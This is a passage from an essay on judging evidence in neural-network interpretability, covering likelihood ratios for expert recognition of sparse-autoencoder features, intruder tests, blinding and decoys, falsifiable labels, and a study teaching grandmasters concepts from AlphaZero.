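- A counterfactual claim is about one particular case, such as whether a model that complied with a harmful request would have refused if its activity had been different.

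On this scheme, a label that predicts when a feature is active supports only an associational claim, however well it predicts. An ablation supports an interventional claim about the change the researchers made and the inputs they used. Calling the feature "the refusal mechanism" goes further, because several explanations may fit the same results. Joshi and colleagues want researchers to state which explanations they cannot tell apart with their evidence. For example, the first successful patch of the carry feature could have worked through a step in the model's addition or through a connection that the search had created.

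A doctor reviewing one patient's slide often wants to know whether the grade would have been lower without the cribriform feature, which is a question at the third level. For a simple change to a network, researchers can check this by running the same slide again with the feature set to zero. Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision, which seems too pessimistic for changes of this kind. But the result applies only to that slide and that change. Setting the feature to zero also differs from removing the cribriform glands from the tissue, which would change many other features too.

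## How much should recognition count, and how can a study make it count for more?

Ablation, steering and a pathologist's recognition can all lead to wrong conclusions about a feature, but they can still be evidence. If a pathologist recognizes cribriform glands in a feature's top examples, the grading model may be more likely to use that feature. How much more likely depends on how often pathologists also recognize features the model does not use.

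### A likelihood ratio for recognition

The likelihood ratio turns this into a number:

likelihood ratio = (chance of recognition if the model uses the feature) / (chance of recognition if it does not)

Multiplying the odds that the model uses the feature by this ratio gives the new odds. A ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

In a hypothetical example, a model has 1,000 features and uses 200 of them, so a randomly chosen feature has a 20% chance of being one it uses. A pathologist recognizes 180 of the used features (90%) and 640 of the unused ones (80%). The model therefore uses 180 of the 820 recognized features, or 22%. Recognition is weak evidence of use here because the pathologist recognizes unused features almost as often as used ones.

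A stricter pathologist recognizes 80% of the used features (160) but only 10% of the unused ones (80). The model then uses 160 of the 240 recognized features, or 67%.

| Recognized if used | Recognized if unused | Likelihood ratio | Chance of use if recognized | Chance of use if not recognized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 1.125 | 22% | 11% |
| 80% | 10% | 8 | 67% | 5% |

An ablation test can make up for weak evidence from recognition. If the expected change in output is ten times as likely when the model uses the feature as when it doesn't, the odds of 180 to 640 become 1,800 to 640, and the probability rises from 22% to 74%. This calculation assumes that the two tests' errors are independent. If strongly active features are both easier to recognize and more likely to disturb the model when removed, 74% is too high. A ratio of 10 may also be optimistic, because later layers can hide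 real effects and unnatural activations can create false ones.

Whether a small rise in probability is useful depends on the decision. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, define the value of a piece of information as the best expected performance with it minus the best expected performance without it. In the invented example, an auditor who has to say whether the model uses each feature can be right 80% of the time by always answering "no". The first pathologist's verdicts don't help, because the probability that the model uses a feature stays below 50% even when the pathologist recognizes it, so "no" is still the best answer. With the second pathologist's verdicts, the auditor can answer "yes" for recognized features and "no" for the others, and get 160 + 720 = 880 of the 1,000 right.

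One act of recognition can have different ratios for different claims. In the BERT experiment, both readers found a pattern for 80% of the neurons, 14% of the random sets of sentences and 82% of the random directions. The ratio is about 6 for the claim that a neuron's examples share a pattern, but about 1 for the claim that the neuron is more meaningful than a random direction.

### Ten features out of a thousand

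These calculations assume that nobody looked at the features before choosing which to show the expert. If a team looks through a thousand features and picks the ten that seem clearest, a pathologist will recognize nearly all ten whether or not the model uses them. Both probabilities in the ratio are then close to 100%, so the pathologist's verdict adds almost nothing to the team's first impression.

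The ten features shown also reveal little about the other 990. If people could name only 2% of the features in an untrained network, a thousand features would still include about 20 clear ones, enough for two showcases of ten. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos warn that researchers who inspect pictures can cherry-pick without intending to, and can see in them what they already believe, as in a Rorschach test. They recommend being more skeptical the more intuitive a result feels.

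A random sample avoids this problem. For *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), two of the researchers inspected 30 randomly drawn features from each SAE, which is enough for a rough estimate. If 24 of the 30 had a clear explanation, the 95% confidence interval for the whole SAE would run from about 61% to 92%.

Researchers often remove some features before they draw the sample, and the result then applies only to the features that remain. The attention study left out any feature that was not active at least once in 100,000 inputs. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) describes a larger test in which an AI model judged 1,000 random features from each image SAE. Before sampling, the researchers removed features that were active too often or hardly ever, and features that responded more strongly to backgrounds. Both filters are reasonable, but a hospital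 that wants to know what share of a model's features it could audit would need to know how many features were removed.

### Finding the intruder

When researchers ask whether some examples share a pattern, a generous reader can say yes to almost anything. In *Reading Tea Leaves*, Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009) replaced this question with one that has a right answer. They studied topic models, programs that find topics in a collection of documents and give every word in the vocabulary a probability within each topic.

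In "Reading Tea Leaves: How Humans Interpret Topic Models", researchers took the five most probable words from a randomly chosen topic and added an intruder. The intruder was improbable in that topic but probable in another, so people could not spot it just because it was rare. Eight online workers then picked the word that did not belong. Most people will quickly pick "apple" from dog, cat, horse, apple, pig and cow. They can only guess when the words are car, teacher, platypus, agile, blue and Zaire, and will be right one time in six.

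The top words of one topic from a collection of *New York Times* articles were "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis". Seven of the eight workers chose "taxis" as the intruder, although the model had put it in the topic. Someone asked to name the topic from only those five words would probably have written "politics" and ignored "taxis".

Chang and colleagues also compared three types of topic model and found that the type that usually predicted new documents best had the topics that people found least coherent. This may be partly because that type links related topics, so the intruder sometimes came from a similar topic and was harder to find.

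Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, adapted the intruder test to SAE features from a small language model. The reader sees five unlabeled passages, four that activate a feature about equally strongly and one that does not activate it. They took the test themselves on 56 features and found the intruder 65% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Assuming they guessed at random whenever they didn't know the answer, they knew it about 56% of the time. Their accuracy rose to 78% on the passages that activated the features most strongly, so a gallery of top-activating examples makes features look more consistent than they are over their whole range.

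They also gave the test to an AI model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its scores correlated with the human scores at 0.85 across features, although it was generally worse than people at recognizing them. That is good support for using an AI judge on ordinary text, but it doesn't show that an AI judge could replace a pathologist.

An intruder can be too easy to find. In *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) gave an AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, features from a model that predicts the shapes of proteins. Each feature was active at certain positions in a protein's chain of amino acids. The AI judge found the intruder in 34.3% of trials. A simple rule that compared only which amino acids were highlighted found it in 36.3%, and 16 of the 17 features that passed with the AI judge also passed with the rule.

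Passing this test was therefore little evidence that a feature tracked a protein's structure or function. Jedryszek and Crook recommend using intruders with the same amino acid highlighted. For a cribriform feature, the equivalent would be an intruder from another pattern 4 tumor without cribriform glands. An intruder showing muscle would be too easy to spot, because almost anyone can tell a strip of muscle from a sheet with holes.

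### Blind raters and decoys

Blinding prevents raters from favoring the features they hope will do well. For *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), five raters judged 150 features from one language model and seven judged 192 from another. Half came from a new type of SAE and half from a standard one. The raters saw them in random order, without knowing which type of SAE or which layer a feature came from. (In one of the models, they did know when they were judging features from attention layers.)

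Blinding also lets a study include decoys, which are features for which the claim is false. The share of decoys that experts recognize estimates the denominator of the likelihood ratio. For the learning claim, the decoys can come from a network with random weights, as long as the experts see them in the same format as the real features.

To test whether experts can recognize the features a model uses, a study should take its decoys from features the trained model has learned but ignores, rather than from a random network. Researchers could remove each feature in a random sample, along with its likely substitutes, and separate the features whose removal clearly changed the output from those whose removal had no effect. A pathologist would then judge both groups without knowing which was which. If the pathologist recognized 40 of 50 used features and 5 of 50 unused ones, the ratio of the recognition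 rates would be 8, with a 95% interval from about 3.4 to 19. Even with a ratio of 3.4, recognition would raise the chance that the model uses a feature from 20% to 46%.

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) comes close to this comparison. Crowdworkers rated features' interpretability from 0 to 100. Randomly chosen features averaged 52.8. The 30 features with the largest estimated effect on a model's choice of singular or plural verbs averaged 62.3, and the 30 with the largest estimated effect on its guesses about people's professions averaged 81.5.

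This suggests that people recognize used features more often than others, so the ratio is probably above 1 for these tasks. But average ratings can't be converted into a ratio, and the random features may have included some that the model uses for other things. Both tasks also depend on familiar properties of words. The difference might be smaller or reversed for a task that people understand less well.

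Forced choice kept people in the HIVE study from simply agreeing with a prediction, and it is also useful for checking labels. Researchers can ask an expert to choose among "cribriform glands" and four distractors, so that no single suggestion anchors the answer. The distractors should be close alternatives, such as "fused glands" and "glomeruloid glands", which are also forms of pattern 4. The expert should also be able to answer "none of these", or they might pick a wrong label because the distractors were worse.

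### Labels that could turn out to be wrong

Leavitt and Morcos argue that interpretability researchers should test falsifiable hypotheses. A prediction that will come true whether or not the hypothesis is correct has a likelihood ratio of 1.

They show how to improve a hypothesis in steps, starting with the claim that neurons selective for some feature are "the foundation" of how networks function, which is too vague to be proved wrong. The next version predicts that such neurons exist. That could be false, but finding a few of them is weak evidence that they matter. A better version predicts that removing them will lower accuracy.

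The strongest version predicts that removing neurons selective for curves will lower accuracy on round objects, and that removing more selective neurons will lower it more. It also includes the competing hypothesis that the network relies more on combinations of neurons, in which case removing a direction that represents curves should do more damage than removing single neurons. Many recognition studies reach only the second version, since "a pathologist will recognize some of our features" would be true of almost any network.

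Jedryszek and Crook further tested the 17 features that passed their intruder test. An AI model described each feature, and the researchers decided by hand what the description predicted before they calculated any results. For example, a feature described as active where a protein binds zinc should be active more often at known zinc-binding positions than at other positions with the same amino acids.

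Every claim about amino acids held up, which is unsurprising because the amino acids had been highlighted for the AI model. The claims about context were a harder test, and 11 of the 16 testable ones held up. The best of these features responded to the HRD motif, a sequence of three amino acids. It was active at 9 of the motif's 23 copies in the data, and in the proteins that contain the motif, it was active on no other amino acid of the same kind.

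If Jedryszek and Crook had published only the zinc and HRD features, readers could not have known that about a third of the claims about context failed. Some of the tests had too little data to detect a real association, so a failed test does not always refute a label. But readers need the number of failures to estimate how often a new label from the same method will be wrong. The successful tests support only the response claim, and Jedryszek and Crook acknowledge that an intervention is needed to test whether the protein model uses these features.

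### What a specialist adds

Borowski and colleagues suggest that future studies could recruit larger groups of laypeople, since people who understood neural networks did no better at their task. That makes sense for units that respond to everyday photographs, but other material requires knowledge of the subject. Chang and colleagues had to remove names of people and places from their topics because early versions of the test required too much encyclopedic knowledge. Few laypeople would recognize the HRD motif as special, though biologists have a name for it.

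A specialist knows more patterns than a layperson, and so will recognize more of the features a model uses, but also more of those it doesn't. As a hypothetical example, a layperson might recognize 30% of used features and 10% of unused ones, while a pathologist might recognize 80% and 40%. The pathologist recognizes far more features, but each recognition is weaker evidence that the model uses the feature, because used features are only twice as likely as unused ones to be recognized, rather than three times.

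A specialist's recognition counts for more when they use their knowledge to reject labels as well as to propose them. A pathologist can notice that a gallery labeled "cribriform glands" also contains fused glands, which a layperson would probably miss. Close distractors and well-matched intruders give the specialist a reason to look for such differences. An open question such as "What do you see here?" mostly rewards a large vocabulary.

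### When nobody recognizes the feature

If an expert does not recognize a feature, the chance that the model uses it falls from 20% to 11% in the first version of the invented example and to 5% in the second. Both figures rest on the assumption that experts recognize most of the features a model uses, which is least safe when the model is better at the task than the experts.

Chess is a good place to test how much recognition should count, because the best programs have been stronger than any human for decades. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) reports that many human concepts can be read from the activity of AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned by playing against itself, without human games. A network can therefore develop features that an expert would recognize even without human examples.

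Other results suggest this familiarity has limits. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) examines a different network that plays at grandmaster level. Concepts such as control of the center could be detected with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50% to 65% in deeper ones. The deeper layers may represent concepts that players have no names for. They may also have discarded information that the network no longer needs once its choice of move is nearly fixed.

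### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that people did not already have and tried to teach them to some of the world's best players. AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring many possible continuations. For each concept, the team compared the continuation AlphaZero preferred with worse ones it had considered, and searched for a direction that was more active at every step of the preferred one. They made each direction as sparse as possible, so that it involved few of the network's units.

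They then applied two filters. The first kept concepts that another network could learn. They trained an earlier version of AlphaZero, which rarely chose the same moves as the final version in these positions, on some of a concept's examples and tested it on new ones. This removed 97.6% of the concepts. The second filter kept concepts that were easier to reconstruct from AlphaZero's games than from human games, and removed 27.1% of those left. Fewer than 20 of every 1,000 candidates would survive both filters, neither of which favored concepts that looked clear to people.

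Four grandmasters, who hold or have held world championship titles, each worked on three or four concepts, with different concepts for each player. They first solved four puzzles per concept, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles, then solved new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers randomly assigned which puzzles the players solved before and after studying the solutions. The players never saw a label or an explanation in words.

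| Grandmaster | Puzzles solved before | Puzzles solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%. In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square, where it helped control the center. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares farther to provoke a pawn move, then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn move weakened the black king just enough for White to give up the queen later and come out ahead. Provoking a weakness is a familiar idea, but the grandmaster had not considered it here. The same grandmaster called another move from this concept useful but "not natural".

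The improvement is encouraging, but the evidence is thin. Scores rose for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, or 11 extra puzzles in total, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small. If each concept counts as one observation, these changes imply a standard error of at least 0.32. The gain would still be significant, but a sign test, which only counts rises against falls, gives p = 0.11.

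A correct answer was whatever AlphaZero would have played, so the scores measure agreement with AlphaZero. The scores may have risen because the players learned the specific concepts, or because AlphaZero's solutions prompted them to look for strange moves in general. Schut and colleagues acknowledge the second possibility, but think that players of this strength already look for such moves. They controlled for general learning when they taught the earlier version of AlphaZero, which improved much less after training on random positions from AlphaZero's games than after training on examples of a concept. They had no such control for the grandmasters. Giving some of the grandmasters random positions to study would have helped to separate the two explanations.

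The scores also can't show that the grandmasters learned the concept the direction represents. Schut and colleagues found it hard to say what the puzzles for one concept had in common. The improvement also doesn't show that AlphaZero's choice of moves depends on the direction. Testing that would require changing the direction and seeing whether AlphaZero still finds the move.

The study does show that a failure to recognize something can be temporary. Before the lesson, some of the best players in the world missed three-quarters of the moves, and after studying a few examples they found nearly half. Researchers who discarded every feature that experts couldn't name at first sight would probably lose some that the experts could have learned to recognize.

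Chess suits this kind of teaching unusually well because AlphaZero's move provides an answer to every puzzle. According to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026), a summary of the magazine's reporting, science has no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles, and scientists would probably not be satisfied with a method they could not explain to their peers. But researchers can measure when a feature in a pathology model is active and use that as the answer. Pathologists could practice on patches with feedback, as people did with the tumor adipose feature, and then predict the feature's activity on new patches. Success would support the response claim even if none of them could name the pattern.
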